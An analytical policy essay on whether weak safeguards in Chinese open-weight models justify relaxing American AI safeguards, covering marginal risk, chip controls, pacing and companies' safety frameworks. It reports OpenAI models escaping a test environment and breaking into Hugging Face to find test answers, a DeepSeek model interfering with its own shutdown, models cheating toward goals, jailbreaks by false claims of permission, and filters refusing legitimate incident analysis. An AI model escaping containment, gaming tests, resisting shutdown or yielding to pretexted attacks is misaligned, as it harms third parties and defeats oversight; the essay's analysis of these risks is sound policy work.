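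How GLM-5.2 compared with the restricted models depended on the task. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that it matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) even rated it equal to Fable 5. But UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind the strongest American models at attacking a simulated company network. So in June 2026 nobody could download a model that matched the best American ones at carrying out a long attack. GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August, but by Z.ai's own figures Mythos 5 was still much better at building exploits.

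Some evidence suggests that criminals would switch to a Chinese model. Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, sometimes by claiming to be protecting their company. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the forums, also said many of the AI-written exploits researchers had found in real use weren't very good. Most criminals lacked the skill to use these models well, so access to one does not guarantee a successful attack.

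Uren also described a hacker in Addis Ababa who had broken into at least 14 companies with help from two American models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models together flagged only ten policy violations, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording his request. Uren thought a hacker could now do the same with a Qwen model on his own computer. The case shows that a plausible lie could defeat American safeguards, but that would be a problem even if no Chinese model existed. It is at least as much a reason to check who users are as it is to give up on safeguards.

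### The value of a few months

The strongest reply to the futility argument is that a restriction can be worthwhile even if it only gains time. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI accepted that advanced hacking ability would almost certainly spread around the world, but argued that democracies should use their temporary lead to build a lasting advantage in defence. If defenders repair a flaw while they have that lead, an attacker who gets a capable model later can't exploit that flaw.

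OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reached a similar conclusion in mid-August. He wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier in hacking, and that one due at the end of the month "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* noted that he linked to the model, GLM-5.3, without naming it.

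Brockman still defended OpenAI's policy of giving its strongest hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, and said the company was strengthening its safety requirements. He urged everyone else to find and fix their own security flaws quickly. He gave the example of his personal website, where a publicly available OpenAI model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, many of them probably harmless on their own. His advice also helps sell OpenAI's security tools, although he acknowledged that competitors offered alternatives.

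*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to run arbitrary code in any of 41 exploit tasks. But K3's failure is weak evidence against Brockman's warning, since GLM-5.3 was clearly better than K3 at building exploits in Z.ai's own tests. These tests don't show whether criminals have made much use of GLM-5.3.

A restriction might also slow down the rival model. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of training their models on millions of exchanges with American ones. Researchers at Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 this way, using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If Anthropic and the researchers are right, Chinese developers catch up partly because they can use American models, and cutting off access would delay them. But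 these are accusations and suspicions, and it is hard to say how far behind Chinese developers would be without training on American models' answers.

### When safeguards block the defenders

A breach at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, in July 2026 gave critics their best example of a safeguard doing harm. They reason as follows:

1. American safeguards block legitimate security work because they can't tell a defender from an attacker.
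2. Chinese models do the same work without refusing.
3. Attackers can use models that don't refuse.

Therefore American developers should loosen their limits on hacking tasks.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent entered the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The security team wanted an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. The log was full of real attack commands, and when the team sent it to leading commercial models, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

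Within days, Sacks wrote that American developers shouldn't hold their models back from tasks that Chinese ones "handle without issue". He also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to help. SiliconANGLE pointed out that this was one user's account, not a benchmark.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. Forlini noted that Delangue's business depends on open models and that he has long opposed restrictions on them. Even so, Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own computers before an attack.

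Two days after Sacks's post, OpenAI announced that its own models were the intruder. Two of them had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test, according to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. The security training company SANS explained that OpenAI had been running them with reduced refusals on hacking tasks. So American models with loosened safeguards had caused the breach that other American models then refused to help investigate. Testers often have to reduce refusals to measure a model's full ability, and the main failure here was in containment. Still, the incident is at least as much a warning about too little control as about too much.

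The complaint that safeguards block defenders is still fair, since they slowed Hugging Face's response to an active intruder. But one incident doesn't show how often this happens, or how many attacks the same filters prevent. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse, but it also readily built exploits in CAISI's tests. These behaviors are hard to separate, because a safeguard that looks only at the request will often treat defenders and attackers alike.

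Taken literally, Sacks's rule would also let the most permissive Chinese developer set the American standard. When jailbroken, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered nearly all of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but that isn't a reason for Claude to do the same. Sacks presumably meant ordinary security work, where his point is much stronger.

For that work, the best reply is to check the user as well as the request. Brockman advised security teams to apply for OpenAI's trusted-access programme and get approval for its defensive model before they need it. Axios reported that OpenAI had made its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June, and SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was working to reduce mistaken refusals. Even with vetting, a company that has not applied in advance may have to wait while an attacker is inside its network.

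Trusted access also can't provide everything that Hugging Face got from GLM-5.2. The team ran the model itself, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. A closed American model could not have provided this even if it had refused nothing, but a sufficiently capable American open-weight model could have.

Sherman drew a lesson about trade rather than safeguards. He accepted that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but argued that a ban on them would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. He wanted policymakers to test which models help defenders instead of sorting them by country. A week later, Cotton proposed banning contractors from using Chinese models. This would create the same problem for any contractor under attack, unless the American open models Cotton also called for were ready in time.

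## How have the same findings been used in favour of restraint?

Supporters of restraint have used the evidence about Chinese models to argue that American developers are far enough ahead to spend time on safety, and that Washington should slow Chinese developers down instead of loosening American safeguards. They also argue that safeguards attract customers, and that the United States and China should have common rules because they face the same danger.

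### Spending a lead on safety

The argument from the lag depends on tests of capability, not of safeguards:

1. American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones.
2. Safety work would use up only part of that time.

Therefore American developers can slow down for safety and still be ahead.

Dario Amodei made an early version of this argument in his February 2025 interview with Schneider. He called his opponents' claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". But he said a country with a two-year lead could perhaps spend six months of it making its own systems safe. He thought two years was the largest lead America could achieve.

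The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. America had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. He put the cost of testing a leading model for dangerous capabilities at about $25 million, or a thousandth of the cost of training it. People at AI companies told him that complexity and delay would raise this to about 1% of the training cost. He allowed another 1% for the next round of safety rules, and calculated that America could then train a model 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of ten times.

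His figures can be turned into time. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth *L* months, an advantage of *r* times is worth

*L* × log₁₀(*r*) months.

With *L* between 12 and 24, the fall from 10 to 9.8 means losing three to six days. Alexander conceded that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might eventually be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% to costs would mean losing five to ten months, which could decide a close race.

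Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Alexander's facts but disputes how he measures the burden of regulation. The blog points out that lawyers make up about 2.5% of Facebook's staff but slow the company down by much more than 2.5%. Rules also tend to accumulate. This is a good objection to any system of approvals, because waiting for permission can delay a company by months even if the paperwork costs little. It is weaker against the bills Alexander was mainly defending, which required large developers to write down their safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and report what they found.

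Neither Amodei nor Alexander relied on CAISI's reports. Amodei gave his interview almost eight months before CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, and Alexander based his argument on chips. UK AISI came closest to using a government estimate in favour of restraint when it described the lag in hacking skill as preparation time. But it meant time for defenders who already have access to the best closed models, not time for developers to make their next model safer.

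CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months, which would support only a modest version of the argument. A developer that spent six months of that lead on safety would have two months left, compared with eighteen in Amodei's example.

The overall lag seems to have been fairly steady. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei compared DeepSeek's V3 with American models seven to ten months older. The policy analyst Tim Fist told a House committee that year that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. But these estimates used different methods, and people disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's results meant that Chinese models were losing ground, while the British testers found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. If DeepSeek's own figure of about two months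 was right, a six-month delay would put an American developer well behind.

CAISI's estimate is also based on publicly released models, so it may understate the American lead if American companies are withholding stronger models. A company that postpones a release may lose customers, but it keeps what it has learned and can keep developing its models. Postponing training reduces the technical lead more than postponing a release does.

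In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questioned how much a lead is worth. He agreed with Amodei that the United States couldn't simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard asked which capabilities mattered and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. If a lead of a few months matters little, the United States loses little through restraint, but it also has less reason for the chip controls that Amodei considers essential.

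### From a biology test to chip controls

Anthropic has used weak Chinese safeguards to support a policy aimed at China instead of a loosening of its own practice. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese developers release capable models with weak safeguards.
2. A close race makes companies and governments in both countries less willing to take precautions.
3. Restricting China's access to advanced chips widens the American lead.

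Therefore the United States should tighten its chip controls, and American developers should use the time this gains to make their models safe.

Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls before he publicly discussed DeepSeek and biological weapons. His January 2025 essay based the case on military and economic power and didn't mention safeguards. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips, and wanted to keep China from getting them. In the interview with Schneider about a week later, he justified the controls as a way to gain time. He raised the biology result separately, in his advice to DeepSeek. In March, Anthropic cited that result when it asked for more government testing.

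By May 2026 Anthropic had linked safety to competition with China. Its paper *2028* (2026) argued that a neck-and-neck race would discourage safety work. It cited CAISI's jailbreak results for DeepSeek's R1-0528 and American models, and an outside assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than leading American models did. According to the paper, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety results by 2025, and none had published results on such weapons. Anthropic called for tighter chip controls and for measures to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers, which it hoped would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

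The safety tests gave Anthropic an additional reason for a policy it already supported, but its argument depends little on them. If every Chinese model refused as reliably as Claude, the race would be just as close and the pressure on American companies much the same. CAISI's result was also a poor guide to Chinese models in general, because it came from a single DeepSeek model that was a year old by then. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better a month later, at least on openly malicious hacking requests.

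The second premise matters more, and Anthropic put it cautiously, writing that a close race "could" make safety efforts harder. The evidence from that summer was mixed. Sacks first responded to Kimi K3 by warning against federal approval of new models, which is just the reaction Anthropic feared. But Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to do safety work, although it was competing with American and Chinese rivals.

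On the third premise, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) judged that export controls had substantially slowed China's progress without stopping it. But slowing Chinese developers doesn't necessarily make their models safer. A shortage of chips is one reason these companies publish their weights, and models with published weights are the hardest to safeguard. Tighter controls might therefore lead to Chinese models that are less capable but even less protected. Anthropic thought Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models closed, but Z.ai later published GLM-5.3.

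A larger lead would not by itself make American developers more careful. They could spend the extra months on safety or on getting further ahead, and Amodei told Schneider that some acceleration would be necessary too. The argument favours restraint only if something, such as a law or an agreement between companies, makes developers use the time for safety.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and sells no chips, so it would gain from the controls and lose little. Nvidia sells chips, so it has the opposite interest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed about China and open models all year.

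### Do customers pay for safeguards?

If customers value safety, restraint may cost less than its critics claim:

1. Some customers prefer models with stronger safeguards.
2. American models have stronger safeguards than Chinese ones.

Therefore restraint wins back some of the business that it loses.

Amodei has long held a version of this view, which he calls a race to the top. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described Anthropic's aim as making safety something AI companies compete on. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explained how he thinks this works, but his main example was about hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practice. He added that something similar "sometimes" happens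 with customers. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, which suggests that caution doesn't fully pay for itself.

Chinese models have many customers despite their poor safety results. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) repeats an estimate by the investment firm a16z that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The estimate leaves out the many startups that use only closed models such as GPT or Claude. Anthropic wrote in its May paper that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier ones. Both statements could be true, and neither shows why customers chose the models they did.

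Price is an obvious reason. UK AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. A customer with simple work would have to value safeguards very highly to pay that much more for them.

A fair test of whether safeguards affect demand would compare models that are equally cheap, open and capable but have different safeguards. OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's V3.1 come closest, because both are open. Gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks far better, but V3.1 received more queries through OpenRouter in its first month. Customers may have wanted the more capable model, since V3.1 also did better on most of CAISI's capability benchmarks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that safeguards put customers off, though it gives little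 evidence that they attract them.

Amodei's own estimate from 2025 is consistent with this. He told Schneider that a model's strength accounted for 80% to 90% of how much it mattered as a competitor, which leaves 10% to 20% for price, safeguards and everything else.

The argument is stronger for resistance to hijacking, which protects customers, than for refusals, which mostly protect other people. Refusals can even drive customers away, as they did at Hugging Face. So customers are probably least willing to pay for the safeguards that most benefit the public.

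### A danger common to both countries

Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, published its article on July 24, 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and days after OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Governments were arguing about whose models people should use, it said, when they should have been asking what the models do. Its case has two premises:

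1. Models from both countries behave dangerously.
2. Rules about who may have a model don't change what the model does.

Therefore governments should concentrate on testing models, whoever built them.

The Chatham House article's main evidence was the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models were running on American chips in an American data centre, so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped them. The article also cited UK AISI research, published the same week, in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach its goal. It criticised Beijing as well as Washington. President Xi had just called for international cooperation on AI and promoted a new organisation to lead it, which Chatham House saw as a way to counter American influence.

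The first premise is well supported for the risk that a model acts against its operators' wishes. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes interfered with its own shutdown in Concordia AI's tests, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a different test. CAISI's jailbreak results for DeepSeek showed that the two countries' models differ more in how readily they help criminals. Chatham House wrote that where a model was built "tells us little" about how to govern it. That is roughly right, but whether a model's weights are public matters a great deal for how to govern it.

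The article advised the British government not to copy any American ban on Chinese models and to use UK AISI's expertise in testing. It didn't call for the United States and China to test models together or adopt common rules. Arguing for either step requires a further premise, that the two governments can check each other's models and believe the results.

They could already check some of them. CAISI can test Chinese weights it has downloaded without anyone's permission, and Concordia AI, in Beijing, has managed to test closed American models. American and Japanese testers have run the same public hacking benchmark on GLM-5.3. Biology would be harder, because a government that considers its test questions too dangerous to publish is unlikely to give them to a rival.

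Both governments have a selfish reason to try, because weak safeguards put both countries at risk. A criminal can use a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 against a hospital in Shanghai as easily as against one in Chicago.

In 2025 Amodei doubted that much would come of this. He told Schneider that, as he understood it, American officials who went to China to discuss AI safety had found little interest there. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, which he thought was still worth having. He said that only very strong evidence of a threat to every country would change the situation, and that people who wanted a pause should first produce that evidence.

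The two governments took a small step towards cooperation in September 2026, when the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the hotline in Part 2 of his essay. A hotline commits governments to much less than joint testing does, since it lets one warn the other about an accident without obliging either to test a model or delay its release. But it could work even between governments that don't trust each other's test results.

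Clark reported in *Import AI 465* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an American standards body, under federal oversight, to review leading models for up to 30 days before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first, and Hassabis hoped they would become a starting point for international standards. China might accept technical tests that its own experts had helped to write, but it has less reason to accept finished rules from Washington, much as Washington is unlikely to accept Xi's new organisation.

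### The dispute over pacing

Late in 2026 the argument about restraint turned to pacing, Amodei's term for slowing the improvement of AI enough for safety work to keep up. In his September essay he argued for pacing because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He was alarmed by what was happening inside leading companies, including his own, and did not give weak safeguards in Chinese models as a reason.

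In the essay, Amodei treated China mainly as a limit on how far America could slow down. He thought that American companies could pace themselves together without giving up the country's lead. He wanted the government to keep its export controls while seeking a safety agreement with China. In Part 2, published on November 30, he rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

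His plan therefore depends on the lag. VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that he wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Ninety days is more than a third of an eight-month lead and three quarters of a four-month one. The lead should shrink by less than that, because people could do other work while they waited, but the wait would recur with each new model. Anthropic has begun on a smaller scale. VandeHei and Allen reported that it had delayed an early stage of training for its next model by six weeks, and Parekh wrote that it was already running a 14-day version of the wait.

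Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. CAISI estimates that America's whole lead is shorter than that. America could take that long and stay ahead only if its lead grew towards the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, or if Chinese developers slowed down too. They might do so without any agreement if, as Anthropic alleges, they rely on American models' answers for training.

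Sacks didn't object to companies slowing down by choice. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability, not a system of approvals, should discipline AI developers. After Part 2 appeared, he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. In the lines VandeHei and Allen quoted, he argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of the rules, but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting. He didn't mention the safety of Chinese models in those lines.

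Yet many of those custom models may be Chinese in origin. Sacks had said so on a podcast in July, citing the coding company Cursor and the startup Thinking Machines as American firms that had built on Kimi K2.5. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he was answering claims that such models were tainted by stolen American technology. He said that treating them as tainted would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He argued that a model was "not a Chinese model anymore" once an American company had downloaded it and trained it further, since the company could run it without sending any data to China.

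He was right about the data, but the model's trained behaviour comes with the weights, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's downloaded models showed. Further training can strengthen or weaken a model's refusals, sometimes by accident. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates have long worried about models like this, which anyone can download and customise until few guardrails are left. Sacks's concern about cost is still reasonable, because a startup can't afford the audits that Anthropic can. But it could run a public jailbreak test on its modified model quite cheaply, as Cisco did with R1.

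## Does an unsafe rival model make American safeguards worth less?

An unsafe rival model makes some American safeguards worth less. A filter that keeps criminals from misusing an American model does less good once they can get the same help from a Chinese one. But a Chinese release doesn't reduce the harm that an American company's own models would do if they broke into other people's computers, so the controls against that are as useful as before. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all written policies that take less careful rivals into account, but none appears to have relaxed a safeguard because of a Chinese model.

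### The harm a safeguard prevents

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for estimating the marginal risk of open models, the risk they add to what already exists. They concluded that existing research could not show how much open models added to the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with what was already available.

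The same idea applies to safeguards. The harm that a safeguard prevents is roughly

*N* × *b* × (*h* − *a*),

where *N* is the number of would-be attackers, *b* is the share of them that the safeguard blocks, *h* is the harm each could do with the American model, and *a* is the harm each could do with the best alternative. That alternative might be a Chinese model, an American open-weight model or a search engine.

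To use invented numbers, suppose 100 people want to use an American model for an attack, and each would do one unit of harm with it. Without a filter, they do 100 units. With a filter that blocks 90% of them, ten people get through and do ten units, and the other 90 turn to the best alternative. If that alternative lets each of them do only 0.1 units, they add nine units. The total falls from 100 to 19, so the filter has prevented 81 units of harm.

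| Harm per attacker with the best alternative (invented) | Harm the filter prevents | Harm that still happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 64 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 95.5 |

The filter blocks the same 90 people in every row. It prevents little harm in the last row because nearly all of it happens anyway, so a model can have low marginal risk even when the world is very dangerous.

Whether the filter is worth keeping also depends on its drawbacks. If a filter on pathogen questions did the equivalent of two units of harm through lost business and blocked research, it would be worth keeping in all three cases. A long delay that prevented as much harm but did 50 units of its own would be worthwhile only in the first. An unsafe rival therefore weakens the case for restraints with large drawbacks well before it weakens the case for a filter like this one.

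American safeguards can also be weak for reasons unrelated to China, as the hacker in Addis Ababa showed. A filter that blocked only 30% of attackers would prevent 27 units even if the alternative were nearly useless, fewer than a 90% filter prevents when the alternative is fairly good.

### Catching up with a moving frontier

The value of *a* rises as rivals improve. Suppose 100 would-be attackers appear every month, and each could do 0.1 units of harm with the best alternative before a rival catches up and 0.95 afterwards. If the rival takes four months to catch up, the filter prevents 360 units of harm in its first year, 324 of them in those four months. If the rival takes eight months, the filter prevents 666 units. The real lag is disputed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models six to 12 months behind closed ones, but it relies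 on studies from 2024 and 2025, and the British testers' newer estimate for hacking was four to seven months.

The alternative can also improve suddenly. In July 2026 Kimi K3 built no complete browser exploits in the testers' trials, but in August GLM-5.3 built some. Someone blocked from building exploits with an American model had a much better alternative within weeks.

In biology, the gap may already have been small a year earlier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biological work, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. If those scores reflected real ability to do harm, a filter on the closed model was blocking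 help that people could have gotten from downloadable models, including OpenAI's own. But the scores are weak evidence of that ability, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. The closed models have also improved since then.

Nobody can recall published weights, but defenders can still lower both *a* and *h* by fixing the flaws attackers would exploit. Defenders have fewer quick fixes in biology, because a new vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software patch.

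Meanwhile, American developers keep raising *h*. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking skill. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for it.

In the invented example, suppose a new American model lets each attacker do three units of harm, while the best alternative still allows 0.95. A 90% filter would prevent about 185 units of harm on the new model, compared with 4.5 on the old one. A developer could therefore have good reason to relax the filter on an old model that rivals have matched and keep a strict one on its newest. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, so its release is a better argument for relaxing limits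 on Mythos Preview than on Mythos 5 or Astra.

### Can blocked attackers switch?

The worked example assumes that everyone the filter blocks can use the alternative. If only half of them manage to run a model that allows 0.95 units, and the rest fall back on a search engine that allows 0.1, the average is 0.525. The filter then prevents about 43 units rather than 4.5.

The hardware and skill needed to run GLM-5.3 will deter some people, but an attacker can instead buy access from a hosting company and look for one that adds no filters of its own. Price is hardly an obstacle, since GLM-5.2 was cheaper than Claude in the British tests.

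The share of cybercriminals who could switch to another model is probably high, judging by hackers' quick interest in GLM-5.2 and the early appearance of weakened versions of GLM-5.3. Skilled attackers also tend to do the most damage and find switching easiest. A filter might therefore stop most people who try to misuse a model but prevent only a small part of the harm. No one has measured how many blocked users move to another model, so this is the most uncertain part of the calculation.

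### Controls on a company's own models

The formula counts only harm by malicious users. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, also covers harm by a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's wishes. Developers guard against malicious users by having the model refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and vetting customers. They can guard against a misaligned model by watching what it does and limiting which systems it can reach.

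A criminal blocked by one model's filter may switch to a rival model, but no other agent takes over when a developer stops its own agent from breaking into a company. An equally capable Chinese model without safeguards might cause a second break-in, but that would not make the first one less harmful.

OpenAI accepted considerable delays and extra computing use to strengthen this kind of control after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company also isolated its research systems more strictly and extended automated monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI published this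 account on August 18, four days after Z.ai launched GLM-5.3.

Competition still makes these controls a greater burden on developers. A two-week pause hurts a developer more if a rival is close behind, even though it prevents just as much harm. Opponents of such a pause have to argue that the burden is too great, not that a Chinese model has made the pause pointless.

Security against theft is also valuable whatever a rival releases. A thief who copied an American model's weights would get the model without its filters and could skip the months that a rival needs to catch up. In the formula, *a* would rise almost to *h*, and the filter on the original would prevent almost nothing. A Chinese release may make one older American model less worth stealing, but the same computers usually hold newer, unreleased models.

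### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full policy sets stricter terms than that summary suggests. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has developed or released a system with dangerous capabilities and has not protected it comparably. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area only if three conditions hold:

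- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to show this.

Almost any sufficiently capable open-weight model would count as lacking comparable safeguards, since it comes without filters or monitoring. The condition about overall risk is therefore the main constraint. It roughly requires *h* − *a* to be close to zero, but OpenAI doesn't say how much extra harm would be "meaningful".

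Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Whenever its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI makes no special announcement of this step, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, addresses this question in a parenthesis. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers how capable and well protected other public models are. If they are similarly capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage doesn't require Google to disclose when it relies on this reasoning or to stay safer than the rival. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework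 v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the policy more generally for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Google sensibly leaves rivals' safeguards out of the factors it lists for judging risks from misaligned models and automated AI research. But it may accept weaker security against theft than it recommends if its models are at least as well protected as similar models elsewhere. This is harder to defend, since poor security at one company does not make theft from another less harmful.

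Anthropic has gone further in changing what it promises. It originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It replaced that commitment in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

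Anthropic's policy unconditionally promises to maintain or improve the company's current protections against chemical and biological weapons, including the filters that screen for such requests. Under the policy, Anthropic therefore could not drop those filters just because a Chinese model had weaker safeguards.

For other decisions, Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk others already create. If it relies partly on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve it.

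Anthropic's policy also makes stricter promises for when rivals are weak or careful. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the policy doesn't say how many months count as significant. A Chinese developer that caught up could therefore end Anthropic's commitment to delay, even if catching up had no effect on Anthropic's filters. If every competitor close to such a model has strong protections, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them.

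### Has anyone used these clauses?

No company appears to have invoked one over a Chinese model. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused while others continued without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". GLM-5.3 came out after that statement, and Anthropic's researchers later found its safeguards easy to get around.

OpenAI's rules require it to publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under its clause. Its public statements since GLM-5.3's launch describe stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes controls at every stage from research to release. Google's use of its parenthesis would be harder to notice, because the comparison is only one of several considerations.

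The companies may have had little to gain. Their newest models were still better at hacking than any Chinese model, so their safeguards probably prevented substantial harm from hacking. OpenAI had also said in August that it would revise its framework, and the revision could change the clause before anyone uses it.

### The least careful developer

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it was new. The objection to all such clauses is that they could let the least careful developer set everyone's standard. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, others could relax theirs in response, and each could truthfully claim to have added only a little risk.

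If every new model let attackers do 5% more harm than the best alternative at the time, the harm per attacker would double in 15 releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, and argues that companies or regulators must first set a level of risk they will tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the same criticism of shifting baselines, but notes that European transport regulation also uses a comparative rule, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. An AI company that compares itself with an unprotected rival has a much lower standard to meet than a railway, which must match good existing practice under that rule.

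*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter checks for models well below it. If American companies made another large advance, a Chinese developer could then release the same dangerous model with less testing than before. The framework acknowledges that a comparison made at release cannot determine how much harm a model will do later.

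A fixed baseline avoids this drift, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already use one for some purposes. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with American and European laws, OpenAI compares how much a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons with how much the tools available in 2021 would help them. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A new Chinese model can't change either baseline. The baselines determine when a model counts as dangerous, but the companies can still consider rivals when they decide how much protection it needs.

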